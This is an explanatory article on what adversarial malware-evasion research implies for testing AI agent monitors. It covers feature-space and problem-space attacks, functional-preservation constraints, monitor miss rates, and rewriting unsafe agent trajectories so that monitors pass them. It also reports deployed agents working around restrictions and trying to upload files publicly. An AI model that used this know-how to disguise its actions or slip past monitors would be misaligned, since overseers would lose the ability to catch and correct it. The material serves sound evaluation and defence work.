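# What adversarial malware research teaches about stress-testing AI agent monitors

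## What are malware classifiers and agent monitors, and how is each tested?

Malware is software designed to do harm, for instance by stealing data or by locking files until the owner pays. A malware classifier is a program that labels a file harmful or harmless, usually with a score. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call outside services, often for many steps without a person checking each one. An agent monitor is another model, or a simpler program, that reads the record of the agent's actions and flags unsafe behavior.

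Malware classifiers and agent monitors both sort inputs into harmful and harmless, and both may face inputs that someone has altered to look harmless. Malware researchers have studied this problem intensively since about the mid-2010s, while research on agent monitors is much newer. Whether the lessons from malware research apply to agent monitors depends a good deal on each detector's inputs and on how people measure its performance.

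### From signatures to learned detectors

Early antivirus programs compared each new file with a database of signatures, which are characteristic fingerprints of known malware. The vendor added a file's signature after an analyst confirmed that the file was malicious. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this method finds only malware that somebody has already collected. By the end of 2020 the antivirus company Kaspersky was detecting an average of 360,000 malicious files a day, so a database of known files was always somewhat behind. Researchers therefore trained machine-learning models on large collections of labelled files, hoping the models would also recognise malware that nobody had seen before.

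A learned classifier works in two steps. A feature mapping, which Ling and colleagues write as φ, turns the file *z* into a list of numbers, and a trained function *f* turns those numbers into a verdict, *f*(φ(*z*)). Files make up the problem space, and the lists of numbers make up the feature space. An attacker has to change the file, but the trained function receives only the numbers.

Some of those numbers are static, meaning that they come from examining the file without running it. They describe its bytes, the readable text inside it, and the header that tells the operating system how to load it. Others are dynamic, meaning that the analyst runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does to files, system settings and the network. This method can miss some malware that does nothing harmful while being analyzed.

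Antivirus products still use signatures, mixed with hand-written rules and machine learning. VirusTotal is a service that scans submitted files with about 70 such products. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used it to build a public test collection of 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did on a new scan at least 30 days after its first appearance. The labels used to test classifiers in this field therefore come from a vote among detectors, taken after a delay. They trained their baseline classifier, which receives 2,568 numbers for each Windows program, on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. This order imitates real use, where a classifier always has to judge files newer than its training data.

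### Trajectories, and how much of them a monitor reads

An agent's trajectory is the record of its run. It contains the request, any visible reasoning, the agent's tool calls and their results, and its final reply. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, defines a trajectory as a sequence of steps *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, each pairing an action with the resulting observation. The monitor must decide whether the agent behaved unsafely at any point in the sequence.

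Earlier guard models were built to judge the last message in a conversation. An agent could send a private file to an outside address at its fourth step, then end with a polite and accurate summary of the work it was asked to do. A check of the summary alone would miss the leak. *AgentDoG* therefore introduces small guard models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, that read the whole run.

Developers differ on how much a monitor should see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares the performance of one monitor model when given the agent's reasoning alone, its actions and final outputs alone, or all three. Across 13 evaluations, the monitor did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions alone. By contrast, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier decides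 whether each potentially risky action by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may go ahead. The designers removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. Restoring both worsened performance on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, which are actions that go beyond what the user would approve.

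These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI measured how well a monitor can infer various properties of an agent's behaviour, some of which may leave little trace in its actions. Anthropic tested whether a monitor could tell if a particular command exceeded what the user had allowed, which can be judged mostly from the command and the user's words. Anthropic describes the two approaches as complementary.

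OpenAI has deployed a monitor that reads everything its internal coding agents see and do, including their tool calls and reasoning. In March 2026, the company said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model. The more severe cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes, so the system detects what an agent has done soon afterward but does not stop it. In practice, several models, including older ones, monitor each trajectory, which partly addresses the concern that a model might fail to report misconduct by a copy of itself. The monitoring had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming.

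By July, OpenAI had added a newer monitor for models that work alone over long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it follows the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates, and neither is very informative without the other. People easily forget the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful. It depends on the traffic, not the detector.

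*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a test set for agent monitors. It contains 1,000 labelled trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging about nine turns each. Language models generated all of them from plans that specified where a risk enters, how the agent fails and what harm follows. The pipeline made paired safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and in some trajectories it planted a risk early that takes effect only several turns later. Human reviewers then checked the whole set and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Each trajectory has only one overall verdict, and the labels don't mark the step where things went wrong. All the trajectories are synthetic and in English, and Li and colleagues warn against treating them as a sample of what deployed agents do.

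On this set, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 87.1% and a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 68.5%. The following counts are derived from those two rates.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trajectories | 433 | 64 | 497 |
| Safe trajectories | 199 | 304 | 503 |

The false positive rate is therefore 199 out of 503, or about 40%. In a test set that is half unsafe, two flags in three are still correct. That share falls when unsafe runs are rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. If only one run in a thousand were unsafe, then among 100,000 runs the monitor would flag 87 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 39,500 of the safe ones, so roughly one flag in 450 would be correct.

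Deployed monitors run at very different settings for this reason. Anthropic reports that the first stage of its classifier, a quick filter, blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. A slower second stage, which re-examines only what the first one flagged, cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. With those final rates and the same one-in-a-thousand traffic, about one flag in six would be correct. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

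Malware researchers usually fix the false positive rate and report recall at that rate. The baseline classifier of Joyce and colleagues catches 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They note that even 1% is too high for many uses, because a product that scans millions of harmless files may need to stay below 0.1%.

When a tester modifies harmful samples to fool the detector, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the detector's miss rate on the modified samples, or the share it passes as harmless. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories to test Claude Code's classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic adds that the 7% is not an estimate of misses on real traffic,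 because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knew. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three levels:

- With full knowledge (a "white-box" attack), the attacker has the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. This level includes the adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and adjusts to it.
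- With partial knowledge ("gray-box"), the attacker might know the architecture but not the trained parameters, or know which features the detector uses.
- With query access only ("black-box"), the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the verdicts.

A 5% attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness if the attacker can only submit queries, but it would be impressive against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against fairly weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks.

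### Harm that looks harmless

Recall on a collection of known harmful samples is an average over the kinds of sample that happened to be collected, but an attacker can choose which kinds to send. If a detector catches 95% of the collection, an attacker who can find out which kinds it misses can send only those, or make more like them.

The malware data give a rough idea of how large the difference can be, even when researchers haven't deliberately altered the files. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first but enough products flagged later. When they tested their classifier on these files together with the harmless files from the ordinary test, a score combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722.

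Part of that fall is a base-rate effect. Half of the ordinary test files were malicious, against about 2% in the harder mix, and precision drops when malicious files become rarer. They also measured the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which does not depend on the base rate. It fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, so the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. The harmless files were the same in both tests, so the classifier is much worse on the evasive files, though the larger fall overstates how much worse.

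Tests of agent monitors have the same gap. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its internal monitor had flagged everything its employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches misconduct people notice, but little evidence that it catches a harmful step that looks like routine work. OpenAI staff said at the time that attacking their own monitor to find its weaknesses was a high priority. *ATBench* does not fill the gap either, because its pipeline is designed for variety and realism, not disguise.

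Automated rewriting tests for this gap. A language model rewrites records of unsafe runs to look more harmless, and the tester measures how many of them a monitor now passes. The result is meaningful only if the rewritten runs are still unsafe, much as an altered malware program must still do its harm. Malware researchers have worked out this requirement as four constraints.

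## When does a modified program count as a valid test of a malware classifier?

A modified program is a valid test of a malware classifier if an attacker could have produced it and it still does its harm. For years, each research group applied its own informal version of this rule. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a general mathematical framework and applied it to images, audio and text as well as programs.

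### Why a list of numbers may match no program

The framework keeps the feature mapping φ and the trained function *f*. The mapping turns a program *z* into a list of *n* numbers, *x* = φ(*z*). Here, *f* gives that list a score, and the detector flags the program if *f*(*x*) is above zero.

The easiest way to test such a detector is a feature-space attack, which changes the numbers that represent a program without changing the program itself. The tester looks for a change δ, also a list of *n* numbers, that makes *f*(*x* + δ) as low as possible. A set of rules, Ω, limits which changes are allowed. For software, Ω might let the tester add features that record calls to the operating system but not remove them. The attack usually runs quickly because an algorithm can use the slope of *f* to find changes that lower it.

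The result is only a list of numbers, though. To test the classifier, the tester needs a program *z*′ with φ(*z*′) = *x* + δ, and such a program may not exist. Pierazzi and colleagues call this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Part of the difficulty is that φ discards information, so many programs share one feature list. If a detector counts how often each byte value occurs in a file, swapping two blocks of code leaves every count unchanged, although the modified file may crash when opened. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, describes feature extraction as "often lossy" for this reason. The other part is that some feature lists match no program. Suppose the features include a file's size and the total length of the readable text inside it. No file of 2,000 bytes contains 5,000 bytes of text, but a search over feature values can easily produce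 that combination unless Ω includes a rule against it. *Tarallo* (2025) states this formally by saying that φ is generally not surjective, which means that some points in feature space correspond to no executable.

This problem mostly doesn't arise for images. The mapping from pixels to a network's internal features is not invertible either, but it is differentiable, so a small change to a pixel produces a small, calculable change in the score. An algorithm can therefore work back from the score to the pixels, and the result is still an image as long as every value is a whole number between 0 and 255. Programs change in discrete steps, so a researcher generally has to alter the program, apply φ again and see how the score changed. One wrong byte can also stop the program from loading. Quiring (2021) found that the two spaces lack a one-to-one relation in most application areas, so feature-space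 attacks do not carry over directly to practice.

### The four constraints

**T** is a sequence of changes to a program *z*, and **T**(*z*) is the altered program. Pierazzi and colleagues require the tester to state four things about **T**(*z*) before the search begins.

The first consideration is the set of available transformations, 𝒯, which are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker might be able to add material to a program but not remove any. The set depends on who the attacker is. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that some changes to a compiled file need only off-the-shelf tools, while others need the source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have. An altered program can therefore be a realistic test of how well a classifier detects the developer's attacks but not the customer's.

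The altered program must also preserve the semantics of the original, meaning what it does when it runs. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same, so a general definition of "same behaviour" would be impossible to apply. Pierazzi and colleagues define it through a suite of automated tests, Υ. Two programs count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test τ in the suite:

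⟦*z*⟧^τ = ⟦**T**(*z*)⟧^τ for all τ ∈ Υ

A test might compare the outputs of the original and modified programs on the same input, or the sequences of system calls they make. Some researchers skip such tests and use only changes that should not affect behaviour, which they describe as preserving semantics by construction. This approach relies on the software making those changes correctly. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, ran Android apps altered in this way and found that many behaved differently.

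Defining equivalence by tests makes the problem manageable, but a sample's validity then depends on which test suite is used. Ling and colleagues say that an altered Windows program must keep its file format, its ability to run, and its maliciousness. A suite that checks only the first two is too weak, because it would accept a data-stealing program that still opens normally but no longer steals anything.

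A suite can also be too strict. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) describes ransomware that switches from encrypting files directly to having another process encrypt them. A comparison of system calls would reject the modified version because the sequence would differ, even though the victim's files are encrypted either way. When the modified program is used to test a malware detector, the suite should ideally check for the harm itself. Researchers use exact equality of behaviour as a stand-in partly because software can check it without anyone having to define the harm.

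Plausibility, Π, means that the altered object must look like an ordinary example of its kind to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually requires human judgment. For instance, researchers who disguised the authorship of source code surveyed developers on whether the result looked human-written.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing, Λ, the set of simple clean-up steps that a defender might run before the classifier. Examples are compressing an image, filtering noise from a recording, or deleting code that a program never uses. The altered object has to come through each step **A** unchanged:

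**A**(**T**(*z*)) = **T**(*z*) for all **A** ∈ Λ

This constraint is meant to exclude evasions that exploit a fragile quirk of the classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a detector for malicious PDF files that had learned to rely on whether a file contained font objects, which has nothing to do with whether the file is harmful. An evasion that depends on such a feature reveals a real flaw, but the defender can easily fix it. Taken literally, the equation is stricter than necessary, because it requires the clean-up to leave the object unchanged, and compression alters nearly every image a little. It would be enough for the detector still to pass the object after the clean-up. In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replaced this constraint with "absent artifacts", a name that emphasizes traces left by the alteration.

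The requirements look rather different from one field to another, as the examples that Pierazzi and colleagues collect from earlier work make clear:

| Object | What has to stay the same | How researchers secured it | Check on plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | What the image shows | A limit on the total change to the pixels | The same limit |
| Audio | The original recording | A limit on the loudness of added noise | The noise resembles faint background noise |
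| Text | The meaning of the sentence | Only look-alike characters and words of similar meaning | Few edits, and a user study |
| Source code | What the program does | Only changes that preserve behaviour | A survey of developers |
| Malicious PDF | Harmful network activity | Running the file in an isolated environment | The file still opens in a reader |

Of these five, only the PDF study ran the altered object and checked whether it still caused harm. The text study's changes are the most similar to rewriting an agent trajectory, but its safeguard is fairly weak, because replacing a single word with one that scores as similar can change a sentence's meaning.

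Scano and colleagues accept the first two constraints but reject the other two, preprocessing and plausibility, as strict requirements. They argue that no machine-learning malware detector to date includes the supposedly trivial clean-up steps, and that finding unused code without running the program is error-prone. They also argue that a malicious app only has to get past the detector, not convince an analyst too. They add that nobody had tested claims about the plausibility of altered Android apps with human participants.

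This objection seems right for a test of the detector alone. If a working malicious program gets past the detector, the detector has failed, even if the program would look odd to an expert. Plausibility matters when testing a whole system in which people review some of the files, and robustness to preprocessing matters when the tester wants to know how hard the flaw will be to fix. A sample still needs available transformations and preserved semantics, because otherwise the attacker could not make it or it would no longer be malware.

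### The attacker's problem in one line

Pierazzi and colleagues combine the constraints into one set, Γ = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ}, and write ⊨ for "satisfies". The tester's task, which is also the attacker's, is then:

minimise *f*(φ(**T**(*z*))) over all **T** ∈ 𝒯, subject to **T**(*z*) ⊨ Γ

The attacker looks for the sequence of available changes whose result has the lowest score, counting only results that still work, look ordinary and survive the clean-up. The evasion succeeds if that score is below zero. A stricter tester can require a score below some −κ, so that the sample passes with a margin.

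The feature-space version replaces the program with its numbers:

minimise *f*(*x* + δ) over all δ, subject to δ ⊨ Ω

Every valid change to a program produces some change in its feature values, so the rules for programs (Γ) determine what the rules for feature values (Ω) should allow. But Γ also contains requirements that Ω cannot express. For example, if a modified program must stay close to the usual size for its kind, but the detector doesn't use size as a feature, no rule about feature values can enforce that requirement.

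### Side-effect features

An attacker who wants a particular change in the numbers often has to alter more of the program than that change alone would suggest. New code may need other code that it depends on, or valid inputs, and this supporting material has features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting extra changes side-effect features and write them as η. If δ\* is the best change in feature space, the altered program has the score

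*f*(φ(**T**(*z*))) = *f*(*x* + δ\* + η)

Suppose a detector gives a program a score of +2.0, where anything above zero means malicious. An ideal change to its feature values would lower the score by 2.5, to −0.5, and the detector would pass it. But the extra material needed to keep the program working raises the score by 0.8, so the real modified program scores 2.0 − 2.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 and the detector still catches it. A feature-space test, which scores only the ideal change, would count this as a successful evasion, while a problem-space test, which scores the real program, would count it as a failure.

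Side effects can also change which alteration is best. A second alteration might lower the score by only 2.2 but need supporting material that adds just 0.1. That program ends at −0.1 and gets through, although the change looked worse on paper. (The sums assume a detector that simply adds up the contributions of its features. In a neural network the features interact, and the combined effect need not equal the sum.)

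η does not always work against the attacker. Supporting material can happen to look harmless and push the score down further. There is one limit on such luck: if δ\* already gives the lowest score that Ω allows, side effects can leave the score where it is or raise it, because the final list of numbers is itself one of the lists that Ω allows. A change that only just crosses the threshold has no such limit and can go either way. The same added material can also have different side effects in two programs, for example because one of them already contains part of it.

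Scano and colleagues measured how large the effect can be by rerunning Pierazzi and colleagues' alteration method on two Android detectors. Drebin records whether an app contains particular features, such as permissions and web addresses, and gives each one a weight. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of Drebin that spreads the weight over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. The table gives the average number of features changed per app.

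| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space attack, no program built | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method, as estimated beforehand | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method, as measured afterwards | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| Scano and colleagues' finer alterations | 1.0 | 6.2 |

On Drebin, the older method changed about four times as many features as its own estimate, and about twenty times as many as the feature-space attack. The finer alterations matched the feature-space attack on both detectors. The gap between feature space and problem space therefore depends heavily on the set of transformations 𝒯, not just on the detector, and a large measured gap may only mean that the tester's transformations are too coarse.

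Pierazzi and colleagues hold that predicting side effects is generally infeasible for software, because nobody can write the constraints in Γ as a formula. Scano and colleagues reply that for Drebin they could list beforehand which features each alteration would affect, and that the list proved accurate. Drebin is a favourable case because each of its features is the presence of a named component. A network that learns its own features from raw bytes would be much harder, and Scano and colleagues limit their claim to detectors for which such a list can be reliably estimated. Their result shows that side effects are sometimes predictable, which is consistent with Pierazzi and colleagues' claim about the general case.

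### What a feature-space test can establish

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about how the two kinds of test relate.

The first gives a necessary condition. A working evasive program can exist only if the feature-space problem has a solution, meaning some δ that satisfies Ω and makes *f*(*x* + δ) negative. To see why, suppose a valid sequence of changes produces a program that the detector passes, and let δ† be the total change in its feature values. The rules for programs are at least as strict as the rules for feature values, so δ† also satisfies Ω and is therefore a solution in feature space.

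The theorem is most useful to testers for ruling out attacks. If no allowed change to the feature values gets past the detector, no modified program will either, so there is no need to build one. This works for monotonic classifiers, which Pierazzi and colleagues discuss as a possible defence. In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature never lowers the score, so if the attacker can only add features, a flagged program stays flagged under every allowed δ. This guarantee fails if the attacker can do more than add features. On Windows malware, such classifiers also had many false positives and a detection rate that was 13% lower on average.

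The theorem does not work in the other direction, and this is why feature-space tests can overstate the threat. A solution in feature space may correspond to no working program, or only to programs whose side effects cancel the gain. *CaFA* (2025), which deals with classifiers for tabular data, likewise describes feature-space attacks as "often *unrealizable*". Suppose a tester finds feature-space solutions for 90 of 100 malicious programs. The true number of programs with a working evasive version could be 90, or 9, or none. (Whether such unrealistic samples are still useful for training a detector is a separate question.)

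A feature-space test can also make a classifier look safer than it is if Ω is too narrow. Researchers often limit the number of features that may change, as they would limit the change to an image. One study that Pierazzi and colleagues criticise stopped at 20. But the attacker's work is in altering the program, and one alteration may change dozens of features with no extra effort. In Pierazzi and colleagues' experiments, evading Sec-SVM took changes to more features than evading Drebin, as the designers of Sec-SVM intended. Still, every altered app that their tool managed to build got past its target detector, whether that was Drebin or the hardened Sec-SVM. They conclude that counting changed features had led to overestimates of Sec-SVM's robustness. A cap on changed features excludes lists of numbers that real programs can have, so Γ no longer lies inside Ω and the theorem's guarantee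 no longer holds.

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. An evasive program certainly exists if the feature-space problem has a solution and, in addition, every change that Ω allows can be realised exactly:

for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a **T** with **T**(*z*) ⊨ Γ and φ(**T**(*z*)) = *x* + δ

The attacker can then adjust the features one at a time, without side effects, until they match the feature-space solution. Digital images come close to this ideal because an attacker can set each pixel independently. When the condition holds, a feature-space test is as good as a test with real objects and takes much less work.

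The requirement that all detector-fooling changes be realisable rarely holds in full for programs, and a successful evasion needs only one that is. Pierazzi and colleagues set this stronger requirement because they want to guarantee that the attacker can find the program, and an attacker may not know in advance which change is realisable.

The theorem has a more practical corollary for cases where the tester can control some features exactly. If the search changes only those features, every solution corresponds to a real program. Together with the first theorem, this gives lower and upper bounds on how many malicious programs have a working evasive version. Suppose that, of 100 malicious programs, 30 have a solution using only the controllable features, and 90 have one using any change that a suitably broad Ω permits. Then between 30 and 90 of them have a working evasive version. The lower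 bound holds even if the search was poor, because each solution is an actual case. The upper bound is reliable only if the tester has shown that the other ten programs have no solution, and a failed search doesn't show that.

### A search that finds nothing

A single working sample proves that a detector can be fooled. A failed search proves much less. Rullo sets out why, writing 𝒱(*m*) for all the versions of a malicious program *m* that preserve its function, and *D* for the detector. The evasive versions form the set

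ℰ(*m*, *D*) = {*m*′ ∈ 𝒱(*m*) : *D* passes *m*′ as harmless}

This set may be empty, in which case the detector catches every working version and no search can succeed. Or it may contain a version that the search did not reach. Rullo shows that no finite number of steps guarantees success for every program, detector and search method, so we can't tell from a failed search alone which is the case.

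This is a statement about the worst case. A tester could check every version in a small enough set, but in practice the sets are too large. Fifty optional changes give about 10¹⁵ combinations, and the tester has to run each version that gets past the detector to find out whether it still works.

Random sampling provides limited assurance. If a tester draws 1,000 working versions at random and the detector catches them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it would miss less than about 0.3% of all working versions. If there are a billion versions, nearly three million could still evade detection, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker also uses the detector's response to each attempt to choose the next, rather than drawing at random.

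A detector's test result can depend heavily on the search tool and the number of queries allowed. Scano and colleagues ran two search tools against the Android detector APIGraph, with 100 malicious apps and at most 40 queries per app. An older tool got 30% of the apps past the detector and their own got 85% (17% and 78% after correcting for apps that had stopped working). With only ten queries per app, the figures were 9% and 66%. A tester who had only the older tool and stopped at ten queries would have reported that the detector resisted 91% of attacks.

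More searching can reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it. A proof can remove it, but only for the transformations the proof covers. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* makes this limit explicit by ordering programs according to whether an attacker can turn one into another using a given set of transformations. If the attacker gains a new transformation, the order changes, and someone has to check whether the old proof still applies.

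## How often do evasive samples still work as malware?

Many researchers who published evasive samples never tested whether the samples still worked. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček et al., 2023) reviewed eleven earlier attacks on malware classifiers and listed seven as having no empirical test of whether the malware still functioned. Of the other four research groups, three used a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, and one examined its changes by hand.

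*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced Gym-Malware, a tool that modifies malware using changes that were supposed to preserve function by construction. When the researchers ran ten randomly chosen evasive samples in a virtual machine, only eight worked properly.

Later tests of Gym-Malware gave worse results. In an experiment reported in *MAB-Malware* (2020), researchers applied Gym-Malware's changes one at a time to malicious programs and compared the programs' behaviour in a sandbox before and after. Only 93 of 253 altered programs (37%) still behaved like the originals. After the researchers reimplemented most of the changes more carefully, 217 of 225 programs (96%) did. Most of the damage therefore came from errors in how Gym-Malware made the changes, not from the kinds of change it tried to make.

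Kozák and colleagues compared four such tools on 100 harmless Windows programs. For one kind of change, the number of programs that still worked ranged from 4 to 98, depending on the tool. They used harmless programs because malware may detect that it is in a sandbox and behave differently, which would make the comparison less reliable. However, tests on harmless programs can't show whether malicious behavior survives the changes. An evasive sample may also combine several changes that would each leave the program working on their own but break it together.

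The two studies also report different results for Gym-Malware itself. After another kind of change, 9 of 48 programs still worked in the first study and 89 of 100 in the second. One study used malware and the other used ordinary Windows files, and they had different rules for what counted as the same behaviour. The functional rate, the share of altered samples that pass a test of preserved function, therefore depends on the programs and the test as well as the tool.

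### Three levels of checking

Scano and colleagues distinguish several levels of testing for Android apps. The easiest to pass is a smoke test, which checks that the altered app builds and installs. A stricter test runs the app and looks for crashes. The strictest compares the app's recorded behaviour with the original's. None of the ten earlier attacks they reviewed had been tested by comparing full records of behaviour. This matters because malicious code often runs in the background, where it can stop working without any visible sign.

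In the strictest test, each original app and its altered version ran on a real phone, for four minutes per pair, while software worked through the app's screens in a consistent order. The test recorded calls to security-related Android functions, such as those for storage and networking. An altered app failed if it crashed or if it didn't call every one of these functions that the original had called.

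They applied the tests to three published attacks and to their own tool, DroidBreaker. The first row of the table covers ADE, the attack from *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020). AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack from 2023, is the older of the two search tools that Scano and colleagues ran against APIGraph.

| Attack | Builds and installs | Runs without crashing | Behaviour matches |
|---|---|---|---|
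| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as published | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Scano and colleagues could not produce any apps from their data with ADE's tool, so they tested altered apps that the tool's developers had released. All of these installed, so they would have passed a smoke test that checked only installation. But of the 50 that Scano and colleagues ran, 30 crashed and another 12 behaved differently from the originals.

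There had been a warning in the original paper. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* reports a check on ten of its 800 altered apps. Two of the ten did not run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but would not run, and three would not install. Three in eight is close to the 20 in 50 that Scano and colleagues found six years later. (The installation failures may have had another cause, since the earlier check used an emulator and some Android apps lack the files they need to install on one.)

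The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues had a functional rate of zero, mostly because of bugs. Its published software built only 4 of 100 apps against one detector and none against another, and none of the four ran. After Scano and colleagues repaired two faults, every app built and ran. The number that also kept their behaviour is 32 in their table and 38 in their text, and nothing else in the paper shows which is right. A low functional rate is good evidence that a published attack success rate is inflated, but weak evidence that attackers can't do better, because an attacker who wanted working malware would fix the bugs too.

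The test also produces some false failures. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that broke even when the researchers unpacked and repacked them without changing anything. In the other two, the recording software could not reconstruct the app's behaviour. Similar failures may have slightly lowered the figures in the other rows. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020) describes running the same function test on every app before altering it, a useful precaution that keeps already broken apps from counting against the attack.

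### Correcting the attack success rate

Scano and colleagues correct the attack success rate for broken samples by multiplying:

corrected success rate = raw success rate × functional rate

AdvDroidZero got 84% of a set of malicious apps past the Drebin detector. In a test of 50 altered apps, 28 (56%) still worked, which suggests that about 47% of the set would both evade Drebin and still work (0.84 × 0.56). Scano and colleagues report 48%. Their other corrected figures for this attack also fit a functional rate nearer 57%, perhaps because 28 is a rounded average over two collections of apps.

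The multiplication assumes that evading and breaking are independent. Let *E* mean that an altered app evades the detector and *F* that it still functions. The tester wants the share of apps that do both:

P(*E* and *F*) = P(*E*) × P(*F* | *E*)

The last term is the share of evasive apps that still work. The correction replaces it with P(*F*), the share of all altered apps that still work, which is right only if evasive apps break as often as the others.

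Without that assumption, the two rates give only a range. Suppose that 84 of 100 altered apps evade the detector and 56 still work. Anywhere from none to all of the 16 apps it catches could be working ones, so between 40% and 56% of the altered apps both work and evade. The corrected figure is near the middle of that range.

This range is much wider when the raw success rate is low. AdvDroidZero got 31% of a newer collection of apps past Drebin, a figure Scano and colleagues correct to 18%. If 56% of the altered apps work, the share that both work and evade could be anywhere from 0% to 31%.

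There are reasons to expect evasion and breakage to be related. A change may fool a detector by destroying the part that made the program harmful, in which case evasive samples would break more often than the rest. Evasive samples could also break less often, if the programs that evade after only a few changes are also the least likely to break.

Researchers can avoid the assumption by testing whether the evasive samples themselves still work. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on Windows malware classifiers, did this and found that between 86% and 97% of the samples that evaded a classifier kept their function, depending on the classifier and its threshold. This variation is also a reason to be careful about applying a single functional rate to every detector, as Scano and colleagues did.

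It is uncertain how much the independence problem affects their figures. They drew the apps for testing at random from those generated against all the detectors, but they don't make clear whether that pool contained only successful evasions. If it did, the 56% is already a rate among evasive apps, averaged over detectors, and the multiplication is better justified.

The 48% corrected success rate may also be too high because the denominators differ. Only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps passed the smoke test, while the 56% functional rate comes from a sample of 50. If all 50 came from apps that had passed, and the raw success rate includes apps that had not, the functional rate should be 0.66 × 0.56, or about 37%. The corrected success rate would then be about 31%. The sample is also small, and 28 functional apps out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 69%. The 48% is therefore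 a rough estimate, but it still suggests that the raw success rate was much too high.

### Working samples that still evade

DroidBreaker's results barely change under the same correction. The table shows the share of malicious apps from the older collection that got past each detector. MaMaDroid classifies an app by patterns in the order of its function calls.

| Detector | AdvDroidZero, raw | AdvDroidZero, corrected | DroidBreaker, raw | DroidBreaker, corrected |
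|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 84% | 48% | 94% | 86% |
| Sec-SVM | 89% | 51% | 96% | 88% |
| APIGraph | 70% | 40% | 95% | 87% |
| MaMaDroid | 93% | 53% | 100% | 92% |

So the stricter test discredited much of the earlier evidence but did not make the detectors look safer. Even the corrected AdvDroidZero figures would be serious for a real product, because the researchers started only with malicious apps that the detector had caught before they were modified.

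The correction also doesn't account for working evasive samples that a weak attack failed to find. On the newer apps, AdvDroidZero's corrected success rate against Drebin was 18%, while DroidBreaker's was 88%.

Scano and colleagues designed both the test and the attack that did best on it, and they left out apps with certain protections that tend to cause unrelated crashes. With 46 passes in 50, the true functional rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. These caveats are far too small to explain the difference from ADE's 8 in 50.

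### Broken function or ordinary variation

Scano and colleagues do not report repeat runs, so they cannot separate damage caused by the attack from differences that would have appeared anyway. Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next because network conditions change, the operating system schedules tasks in a different order, and some malware is designed to wait or make random choices to frustrate analysis.

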